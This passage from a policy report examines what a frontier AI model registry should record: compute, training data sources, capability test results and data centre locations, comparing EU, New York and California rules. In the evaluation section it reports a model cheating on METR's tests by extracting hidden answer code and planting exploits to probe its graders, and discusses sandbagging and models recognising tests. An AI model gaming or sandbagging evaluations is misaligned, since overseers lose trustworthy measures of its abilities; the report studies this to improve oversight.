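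As one remedy, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and run-time compute. This sum would be difficult to record in a registry. A finished training run has one total, but run-time compute changes with every request, and customers may control it. Someone would also have to choose the weights.

### Compute as a first filter

The AI researcher Sara Hooker calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Defenders of these thresholds mostly accept that they have weaknesses but argue that compute is still the best place to start. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one at present, because it combines model size and training data in a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily. *Toward a Global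 Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that compute is objective and allows early intervention. Developers have to reserve chips long before training ends, so they know roughly how much compute they will use before there is a finished model to test.

*Beyond Training* criticizes the thresholds for ignoring run-time compute but still calls them a "useful pre-screen". Mistakes in a pre-screen are acceptable if someone corrects them later, and the EU has ways to do that. A provider above the threshold can present evidence, such as test results, that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

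New York has a much weaker version of this defence. The New York State Senate's text fixes the 10^26 threshold in statute and gives DIGIT no express power to cover a dangerous model below it. The office can recommend amendments in its required annual reports, which begin in 2028, but the legislature need not adopt them. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it will have fallen about threefold from the day the law takes effect to the first report.

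Most of the criticisms are about using compute to decide who must register, and they are much weaker as objections to recording compute as one field in an entry. It is useful to know when a new model matches an old one's test results with a tenth of the compute, and officials can see this only if they have both compute figures. Reliable figures in the registry would also let them measure efficiency gains directly, whereas outside researchers now have to estimate the compute behind many of the most important models.

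Developers should separately report the compute used for pre-training, post-training and generating private synthetic data, because officials in different jurisdictions can't apply their own counting rules to a single total. The entry for a distilled model should name its parent model, and any test results should be listed with the amount of run-time compute used to produce them. Developers already need most of these numbers to plan and pay for a training run.

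## Training data sources

The token count used to estimate compute is the simplest fact about a model's training data. Officials could ask for five levels of detail:

- The amount, usually in tokens, helps them check a compute figure.
- The type, such as text, video or genetic sequences, can reveal that a model learned from data useful for making weapons.
- Named sources, such as a public dataset, a website or another company's model, help authors find out whether a developer used their work, and help developers find out whether a rival trained on their model's outputs.
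- The means of collection, such as crawling websites, buying licences or saving users' chats, helps officials judge whether the developer had a right to the data, including any personal data in it.
- The data itself would settle whether it includes a particular book, medical record or virus genome.

None of the regimes below requires developers to hand over their training data. At about four bytes per token, 20 trillion tokens of text would fill 80 terabytes, and a government copy would contain the same copyrighted books and personal details that people had complained about.

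Regulators can make some progress on personal data without a copy of the training data. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, reported in 2026 that ten large developers had made or promised changes under its supervision, including clearer information for the public. It also acknowledged that current training practices make it technically hard to comply with UK data protection law.

### Why the 2024 design stops at amount and type

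McKernon and colleagues would collect only the first two levels. Developers would report the number of tokens to within 5% and choose data types from a fixed list. The suggested types are text, images, audio, video, genetic or biological data, and data on properties such as chemical toxicity. Labelled images of people and isolated recordings of voices would have their own subcategories.

The list doesn't quite fit the design's entry rules. A model trained with only 10^23 operations must be registered if it was trained mainly on high-risk data, but a ticked box doesn't show whether the training data was mostly genomes or included only a few. The suggested types also omit nuclear technology and cybersecurity, which are among the design's high-risk fields.

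Developers would not initially have to disclose the sources or copyright status of their training data. The registry's designers expected such a requirement to meet "major pushback" that could delay or disrupt the whole registry, because training data is a competitive advantage and details of its origin can expose a developer to lawsuits and public criticism. They suggest that a registry could track provenance later. Their executive summary lists provenance among the contents of an entry, but their detailed recommendation leaves it out.

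### What the EU makes public

The EU's AI Act divides information about training data between two documents. One is the technical documentation, which under Annex XI covers the data's type and origin and how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned it. Providers give this information to the AI Office only on request, as they do the model's architecture and parameter count. Providers that sign the Code of Practice must also keep the documentation current and retain old versions for ten years, according to Kyrychenko and colleagues.

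The other document is a public summary of training content. Providers of open-source models must publish one too, although they are exempt from the technical documentation unless their model poses systemic risk. The form is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), and the detail it requires depends on the source:

- For the corpus as a whole, providers choose one of three size ranges for each type of data. For text, these are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion.
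- They name each "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, and describe the rest in general terms.
- If they crawled websites, they give the crawler's name, purpose and behaviour (such as whether it respects paywalls) and the dates of collection. They also list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.
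- For data licensed from rightsholders, they state only that they have licences and for which types of data. They name other private datasets only if these are publicly known.
- They state whether they trained on users' data, and describe the services it came from.

Providers must also explain how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs from data mining. They don't have to disclose the proportions of their data mix.

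The summary is due by the time the model goes on the EU market, or by 2 August 2027 for models released before August 2025. If a provider trains the model further on data that changes the summary's content, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is materially significant. A provider that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

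### California's data law

California's AB 2013, which is separate from SB 53 and has no compute threshold, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their own websites (Civil Code section 3111). The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies again before each new release or substantial modification. The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers their sources or owners, volume, copyright status and any personal information, according to Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*. The law doesn't require developers to file anything with the state and provides no compliance mechanism.

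It is unclear how much detail is enough. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup asks whether a developer could list its sources without matching them to datasets. A developer that bought several datasets from one data broker might then disclose little more than the broker's name.

### One corpus on two forms

Suppose Northlight trained Lumen twice through a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, which gives the 40 trillion training tokens in the earlier compute example. Corvus is an invented competitor's model that is already on the market.

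| Part of the corpus | 2024 design | EU public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus, 20 trillion tokens | Token count, within 5% | "More than 10 trillion tokens" |
| 9 trillion from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | Text | Dataset named, with a link |
| 0.9 trillion from a public collection of computer code | Text | Dataset named, with a link |
| 0.1 trillion from a public database of virus genomes | Genetic data | Perhaps only a general description |
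| 6 trillion from 3 million websites that Northlight crawled | Text | Crawler details and 300,000 domain names |
| 1 trillion licensed from publishers | Text | Licences and data type, but no publishers' names |
| 0.5 trillion from users' chats | Text | Use of chats confirmed, service described |
| 2.5 trillion generated by Corvus | Text | Corvus named, with a link to its summary if available |

An official can use the 2024 entry to check Lumen's compute only if Northlight counts repeated tokens. Leaving out repeats would reduce the count from 40 trillion tokens to 20 trillion, which would halve the earlier compute estimate and put Lumen below New York's threshold. McKernon and colleagues don't specify which count to report, so a registry should require both.

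The EU summary is much less useful for this check. It gives the size of the corpus before training, so it doesn't count data repeated during training, and its top range has no upper limit. An official who obtained the parameter count separately could conclude only that training Lumen took more than 3 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold, but Lumen may or may not exceed New York's.

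The 2024 entry also shows the virus genomes more clearly. In the EU summary, how clearly they appear depends on how Northlight classifies them. If it classifies them as text, they are 1% of its public text data, and it can describe them vaguely. If it classifies them as "other", they are 100% of its public data of that type, and it must name the database.

Officials can learn almost nothing about copyright or personal data from the 2024 entry, because books, chats and licensed news articles are all recorded as text. A newspaper that finds its domain in Northlight's EU summary knows that Northlight trained on something from its site, but not which articles. If the domain isn't listed, Northlight may still have trained on the newspaper's articles. The site could be among the 2.7 million smaller ones, or the articles could be in Common Crawl, whose contents the domain list doesn't cover. The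 Commission recommends that providers answer questions about unlisted domains, but they don't have to.

### When the source is another model

More than a tenth of Lumen's corpus is synthetic data from Corvus, so Lumen is partly a distilled model. The 2024 entry would not show this. In the EU, a provider must disclose that it trained on another model's outputs, including feedback used in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't have to report using a model only to clean or label data.

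If the other model is on the market, the provider names it and links to its summary where there is one. A publisher can then follow the link from Lumen's summary to Corvus's and look for its own site there. Corvus may not have a summary yet if it is old enough not to need one until August 2027.

A developer could hide its sources by training an unreleased model on pirated books, using it to write 2 trillion tokens of text, and reporting only synthetic data for the public model trained on that text. To prevent this, the Commission requires providers to describe an unreleased model's training data in general terms, if they know what it was and rightsholders may need the information.

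Another gap, which is harder to close, arises when a third party publishes a dataset of Corvus's answers. A provider that uses the dataset reports it as a public dataset, and doesn't have to name it or Corvus if it falls below the 3% line.

The field also relies on developers to report honestly, even when they have a strong reason not to. A developer that copied a rival's model in violation of the rival's terms would have to admit it on a public form. Officials could check a suspicious entry against the rival's access logs, but those logs might show only that an anonymous customer had made millions of requests.

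### How complete the published summaries are

According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI gave only a very brief description of GPT-5's training data when it released the model in August 2025, days after the EU duty took effect, and Google did much the same with Gemini 3 that November.

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for public summaries of the training content of general-purpose AI models (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft. They scored all five on up to 242 points, giving more weight to more important fields.

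| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The document wasn't labelled as an EU summary, so Microsoft may not have meant it as one. Hugging Face's summary was much better, but it still lacked the field for naming models on the market that had generated synthetic data, and put the answer in the wrong place.

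These scores measure how well developers filled in the template, since outsiders can't check most of the answers against the data. They also favour developers with little to report. Bria, for example, trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little detail. Still, the results show that small teams can complete the template, which weakens any claim that it is too burdensome for OpenAI or Google.

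OpenAI's first summaries appeared just before EU enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, more than seven months after that model's release. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applies its disclosures on data types and quantities to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission allows one summary to cover several versions only if each version's summary would have identical contents. Because the size ranges are so wide, the contents may often be identical even after a developer adds trillions of tokens.

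By then many more summaries were available. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template requires it. Some, including Mistral, didn't name their crawlers either, so website owners couldn't tell whose crawler was collecting their pages. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the lab, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, later counted 80 summaries and still found vague and incomplete answers.

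In late August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor joined informal talks. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) gives a similar number for all the requests, including those about safety.

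The summaries are hard to find. Maynard points out in *EU AI Act* that each provider publishes its own and no official registry collects them. Bria's, for example, was a file on Google Drive. The Commission could fix this with little effort by requiring providers to file a copy with the AI Office.

### Trade secrets and confidential filing

Developers object to naming sources mainly because competitors could copy their choices. xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court, arguing that it exposes trade secrets and is unconstitutionally vague. According to *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, commentators at the Institute for Law & AI replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had complied, which suggests that developers can satisfy the law without revealing anything sensitive. But the two companies' compliance could also mean that the law requires very little.

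The objection is strongest for the exact data mix, since a competitor could copy the proportions. It is weaker for the names of large public datasets, which competitors can already download.

Confidential filing would let officials see the mix of training data without revealing it to competitors. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report how they collect, curate and filter data only to government, while sharing information about risks more widely. Gillian Hadfield co-wrote both this proposal and the 2024 registry design, which would require much less information about data. The difference may be because the reporting framework would be voluntary, whereas registration would be compulsory.

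Confidential filing answers the objection about competitors if the government keeps the filings secure. It doesn't help authors enforce their rights, because they never see the information. It also doesn't fully protect developers from lawsuits, because a court might order them to disclose the same facts. But fear of liability is a poor reason for secrecy, since one purpose of the training data summary the EU requires is to help people enforce their rights.

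A registry needs both a public summary and a confidential filing. The filing should give token counts for each type of data, with and without repeats, and the share from each major source. It should also name every model whose outputs the developer knowingly used for training, and every dataset on pathogens or toxic chemicals, however small. A percentage cut-off for reporting makes sense for web pages, but 0.1 trillion tokens of virus genomes matter even in a corpus of 20 trillion tokens.

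## Capability evaluation results

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as break into a computer network or help a novice plan a chemical synthesis. Compute and training data are only indirect signs of these abilities. McKernon and colleagues propose that a registry also collect the results of safety tests (whether the model can cause harm by accident or through misuse), security tests (whether attackers can reach the model or its weights) and alignment tests (whether the model's goals match its users').

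Officials would learn little if a developer recorded only a test name and a score, such as "ARC-AGI-3: 62.7%", because a score depends on the set-up and scoring rules as well as the model. Two results from 2026 show how much difference the set-up and rules can make.

### GPT-6 Astra and the software around it

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to explore each game, infer its rules and goal, and plan a way to win. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with a human baseline, the median for people who completed the same level, rather than measuring the percentage of games won. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, presumably because some testers gave up or took more actions than the baseline.

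To play a game, a language model needs software, called a harness, that shows it each screen, carries out its moves and determines how much of the earlier play it can still see. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's flagship model with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve their hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

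| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while the 62.7% run cost about $26,000. An official who saw only one of these twelve scores could conclude that Astra was a poor player or an almost perfect one, depending on which score it was.

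OpenAI had already found the likely reason with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its argument that tests should use its customers' settings is fair. ARC Prize also has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, since it allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. A registry needs both results so that officials can compare models using the Standard harness and judge what people could do with Astra using the harness that gets the most out of it.

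These details are quickly lost when scores are reported. The opening lines of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, give the 99.9% score without naming the harness. News outlets then compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage did the same. The improvement from Sol to Astra was about eightfold with the Standard harness, but the published comparison made it look almost thirteenfold.

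### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task would take a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean the model can run for 11 hours. The model may finish an 11-hour task much faster than a person would.

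METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests used to grade it. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same kind of harness.

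| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. The longest tasks take a person about a day, so 270 hours is far beyond what the test can measure. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several informative long tasks. That helps explain why the confidence interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

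None of the three methods is correct for every purpose. If testers count cheating as failure, they measure how often the model does the job as intended but may underestimate its ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. If they count cheating as success, they measure how often the model gets a passing mark by any means. Officials may also care more about the cheating than about the task, since a model that fails a coding problem by stealing the answer has still shown some skill at hacking.

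METR had to judge Sol's capabilities from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

### What an entry should record with each score

For each result, a registry should require:

- the exact model version, since a developer may test a different version from the one it releases;
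- the harness, and any tools the model could use;
- the effort testers made to draw out the model's ability, for example with better prompts, further training or more run-time compute;
- whether the model's safeguards were on or off;
- the number of attempts at each task, and whether one success was enough;
- the uncertainty, usually as a confidence interval;
- how often the model cheated, and how the testers scored it;
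- any signs that the model recognized the test;
- who ran the test, and who could review or block the findings.

Tools can change what a result measures. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code, and Astra built small programs to map mazes and predict guards' movements. The human testers had no such help, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

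The number of attempts matters most for dangerous abilities. Suppose Northlight, the invented developer, tests whether Lumen can take over a simulated company network, and Lumen succeeds in 8 of 100 attempts, a success rate of 8% (95% confidence interval about 4% to 15%). If the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try ten times has about a 57% chance of succeeding at least once, so Northlight could honestly report either 8% or 57%.

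Results with safeguards on show what an ordinary customer could get from the model, while results with safeguards off show what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting around the filters. Results with safeguards off are more relevant when the developer publishes the weights, because users can then remove the safeguards themselves. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer restrictions. METR's summary doesn't specify which version it used to measure the time horizon, so even a careful tester can leave out a detail that a registry would need.

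A model that recognizes a test might deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in ordinary use. METR had access to Sol's raw chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it answers, and observed it reasoning about the test environment. Testers without that access could easily miss such signs, so an entry that reports none should explain how the testers looked for them. METR warns that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it.

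METR tested Sol under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's legal and communications staff to approve METR's post. METR reports that the review did not change METR's conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What developers have to report

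The 2024 design lists seven items that a registry could request about tests a developer has already done:

- the types of test;
- a brief description of the methods;
- the main scores, with breakdowns where available;
- results for individual tasks, where possible;
- the results of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get past the model's safeguards or exploit its weaknesses;
- safety and security risks, with proposed remedies;
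- any mismatch between the model's behaviour and its intended goals.

Results for individual tasks would be the most useful, because officials could use them to rescore a test under a different rule on cheating or calculate a missing confidence interval. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers also provide the code and data behind their safety tests. Developers would share the results with government, other participating developers and independent experts.

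The 2024 design would not require any particular test at first, because it describes the available ones as too immature. It also warns of "safety-washing", in which the public trusts a model because it passed a test that wasn't sensitive enough to detect the danger. Tests would become a condition of registration once better ones exist.

New York's law requires much less detail. The New York State Senate's text requires large frontier developers to summarize, in their public transparency reports, their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their own safety frameworks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident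 must involve expert-level help with weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A developer therefore doesn't have to report that its model is good at small-scale fraud.

The text doesn't require test names, scores or methods, so a few paragraphs might be enough. A developer can also comply by putting the summaries in a system card, the longer technical document that many developers publish with a new model. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the unredacted version for five years. California's reports must cover the same points.

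The fullest requirements are in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. In its Safety and Security chapter, the European Commission (2025) describes a document called the Safety and Security Model Report. Companies that sign the Code must give it to the AI Office by the time they put a systemic-risk model on the market, although the office may allow up to 15 extra business days if they file an interim report. They can redact only what national security law requires. The Model Report includes:

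- a description of the model, its expected uses and the principles that the developer intends it to follow;
- the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- all test results relevant to systemic risk, with the tasks, scoring and methods used to draw out the model's ability;
- comparisons of those results with human performance, other versions and other test settings;
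- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- the safeguards, their limitations and the security measures;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using them;
- plans for developing the model over the next six months;
- discoveries that could change the risks more widely, such as a much more efficient model design.

The Code also requires companies to test their models for four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as the relevant misusers could. They should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and at least 20 business days for most tests.

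| Condition | 2024 design | New York and California | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Not specified | Not specified | Scores compared across versions |
| Harness and tools | Brief description of methods | Not specified | Required |
| Effort to draw out ability | Not specified | Not specified | Required |
| Safeguards on or off | Successful attempts to bypass them | Not specified | Risks compared with safeguards and with ability fully drawn out |
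| Number of attempts | Not specified | Not specified | Only as part of the method |
| Uncertainty | Not specified | Not specified | Partly, through safety margins |
| Cheating | Not specified | Not specified | Only as part of the scoring method |
| Signs of test recognition | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified, but testers must minimize deception |
| Who ran the test | Not specified | Extent of outside involvement | Required |

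Even under the EU's requirements, a model's cheating on evaluations may go unreported. If a model cheats in a tenth of its attempts, five random samples have only about a 41% chance of including one of those attempts. The AI Office can request more samples, and companies must provide any that materially affect the understanding of a risk. A registry field for the rate of detected cheating would be simpler.

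### Fixed tests or developers' own choice

None of these rules requires every developer to run a particular test, so developers can choose tests that suit their models and replace ones that have become too easy. For example, a company that trains a model on virus genomes can test it much more thoroughly in biology than in other fields.

Developers can report results selectively. They want a high score in programming because it helps sell the model, but they would prefer a low score in weapons design. Northlight could run twelve hacking tests and report only the eight in which Lumen did worst. To address this, the EU Code requires developers to report all relevant results, although the AI Office would have trouble discovering an omitted test.

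Officials could compare models directly if every developer ran the same tests under the same conditions, but fixed tests can become useless within a few releases. With the Standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI also claims scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult math problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Once a model has a perfect score, the test can't measure further improvement. Developers may also train on the questions, by accident or on purpose, which raises scores without a matching gain in ability.

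Writing particular tests into a statute would be a mistake. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, notes the "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation" but still lists testing before release among the areas where the public needs more information. A registry office could maintain a short list of common tests and revise it without new legislation. When it replaced a test, it could have developers run the old and new tests on the same model, so that officials could relate the two sets of scores. Developers would also report their own tests.

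### Recording the distance to danger

Officials most need to know how close a model is to being dangerous, which may not be clear from any test score. An entry could record the developer's own danger thresholds, how close the model is to each one, and the evidence for that assessment.

Developers already have to produce much of this information. New York requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks that explain how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The EU Code generally requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It also requires developers to leave a safety margin in case their tests missed some of the model's ability, the model improves later, or someone gets around its safeguards.

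Lumen's entry for cyberattacks might look like this:

| Field | Northlight's answer |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Takes over the simulated network in 20% of single attempts |
| Date adopted | 10 January 2027 |
| Result | 8 of 100 attempts, safeguards off |
| 95% confidence interval | About 4% to 15% |
| Previous version's result | 2 of 100 attempts |
| Distance to threshold | 12 percentage points, or about 5 from the top of the interval |
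| Conclusion | Threshold not reached |

An official could learn much more from this than from "8%" alone. The jump from the previous result suggests that the next version might cross the threshold, and a registry could require an update after one that large. The official could also ask Northlight why its threshold is based on single attempts when attackers can try repeatedly.

This format also works when a test doesn't produce a reliable number. If OpenAI had set a threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours, Sol would have been below it if cheating counted as failure, and above it under the other two methods. METR nevertheless judged that Sol did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A registry could record that judgement and METR's reasons, along with all three estimates.

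The main drawback of comparing results with developers' thresholds is that developers set those thresholds themselves. Two companies could call very different levels of danger "critical", so officials would still need common tests to compare their models. A developer could also raise a threshold just before its model reached it. New York's law makes this harder to hide, because a large frontier developer must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. When a threshold changes, the registry should keep the old one in the entry and show how far the model's results are from both the old and the new.

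### Whether a duty to report discourages testing

A developer that has to report bad results might decide not to look for them. This is a problem for the 2024 design because it covers only tests that developers have done, so a developer that did no testing could truthfully leave the whole section blank.

Kolt and colleagues expect the opposite effect, arguing that mandatory reporting could discourage developers from rushing at the expense of safety because outsiders could examine their claims. Their prediction is more convincing for some tests than for others. Developers will keep testing programming and mathematics because customers want to see the scores. They have less commercial reason to test whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, so they would be most likely to drop that kind of test.

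A registry can reduce this problem by listing the main dangers and requiring an answer for each. A developer that hadn't tested for one would have to write "not tested" and explain why. Officials should treat that answer as a reason for concern. The EU Code takes a similar approach to outside testing. If a company can't find a qualified evaluator, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

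New York's law also gives large developers a reason to keep testing. A company that skips an assessment promised in its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. It could promise less, but the framework is public, so officials and competitors would notice.

Developers also have less to fear from a registry than from a licensing system, because officials can't use a bad result to refuse registration. Developers have a stronger incentive to avoid testing under the EU Code, since a company that finds an unacceptable risk may have to restrict or withdraw its model. That makes it more important for the Code to require tests as well as reports.

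The duty to report could cover tests that informed a decision to release or use the model, along with any result that came close to a danger threshold. It should not cover every informal experiment, because researchers might then stop trying new ways to expose a model's weaknesses. Under this rule, Northlight's engineers could try a new hacking test on Lumen without filing a report, unless Lumen's result came close to a danger threshold.

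## Compute location and weight security

An attacker could directly use information in a registry entry about where a developer trains and runs its model and how it protects the weights. Officials have good reasons to ask about both, so a registry needs enough detail to be useful to them without giving much help to a thief or saboteur.

### What officials could do with a location

Location can decide whether a law applies. The New York State Senate's text covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If Northlight, the invented developer, trained Lumen in Buffalo but sold it only to companies in Texas, the training site alone would bring Lumen under the Act. Location also affects which authorities can inspect a site or seize equipment; a New York court order, for example, has little direct force over servers in Norway.

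Officials who enforce export controls need to know where chips end up. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. If a developer reports that it rents 20,000 of these chips in a third country, officials can compare its statement with the exporter's paperwork. This helps only with developers that file honestly, and those that buy smuggled chips probably won't.

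Governments can also protect sites better if they know what is in them. For example, a single fire or attack could stop three registered models that run on the same campus, which matters if hospitals or power companies depend on them.

Finally, knowing a data centre's location helps officials check a reported compute figure, because the site's electricity use limits how many chips it can run. Northlight reported 50,000 chips for Lumen's training run. If each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, they use about 70 megawatts. If the power company's records show 140 megawatts, the site may be running 100,000 chips, and officials can ask what the other 50,000 were used for. The explanation may be innocent, such as a second model in training.

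A developer might train a model on one campus and serve customers from twenty, so a registry entry with one address is rarely enough. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, distinguishes five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research on the trained model, the developer's internal use, service to customers over the internet, and use by another organization on its own machines.

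### Two proposals for the location field

Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report compute locations only to government. Their examples of cybersecurity information include the cloud providers, computing resources and physical data centres used for each training run. Developers would also list the hardware, including networking equipment, and any known vulnerabilities in the hardware and software they used.

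McKernon and colleagues advise against collecting detailed hardware information. They would require only the total speed of the clusters that train and run the model, whether the model runs on the developer's own machines or a cloud service, and the name of any cloud provider. They also suggest, less firmly, recording the number and types of chips and any large change in capacity.

They worry that addresses could guide sabotage, espionage or physical attacks, and that equipment details could help hackers choose which data centre to steal from. They also expect developers to resist sharing this information, and see no clear, immediate advantage for governments in having it.

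That last reason is the weakest, because officials have many uses for a location. Even the field that the designers prefer is hard to check without a location. Northlight's 50,000 chips have a combined peak speed of 5 × 10^19 operations per second, so they could perform at most about 3 × 10^26 operations in 70 days. This limit is useful only if the reported speed is right, and officials need to know where the cluster is to inspect or meter it.

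The designers cite two American security failures to justify their caution. In 2015, hackers based in China stole 22.1 million records from the Office of Personnel Management, which is a good reason to limit what any government database contains. The other failure, in which a nun and two other pacifists broke into a facility that held 100 tons of enriched uranium, is a poor argument for secret addresses, because the facility's location was already public and its physical security failed.

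### How much is already public

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI publishes a database of the locations and estimated power capacity of major AI data centres, compiled from sources such as satellite images, building permits and company announcements. A foreign intelligence service can therefore find many of the largest training sites without breaking into a registry, and it probably has better satellite images of its own.

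This weakens the case for leaving the addresses of large campuses out of a confidential entry, and means the 2024 design's substitute fields hide less than they seem to. If Northlight reports a cluster of 50,000 chips at Cirrus, the invented cloud company, and only one Cirrus site has enough power for them, anyone with the public map can work out the address.

But satellite images of buildings and cooling equipment can't show which hall stores a model's weights or how its network connects to the internet. Outside researchers are also more likely to miss the smaller sites that serve customers. An entry that linked each model to a site, a hall and a list of equipment would save an attacker a lot of work, even if some of the facts were already public. The designers' objection is much stronger for this kind of detail.

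A registry could therefore ask for more detail about where a model was trained than about where it is stored. For each site that did at least a tenth of the training, the developer would give the address, the operator, the dates, and the number and type of chips. For sites that serve customers, it would name only the countries and cloud providers.

The EU Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* already requires developers that sign it to keep a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where they store unreleased weights, so officials don't need their own list. A government registry entry could record that the developer's list exists, how many locations it covers and when the developer last checked it. Officials could read the list at the developer's office if they needed it after a theft.

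### What protects the weights

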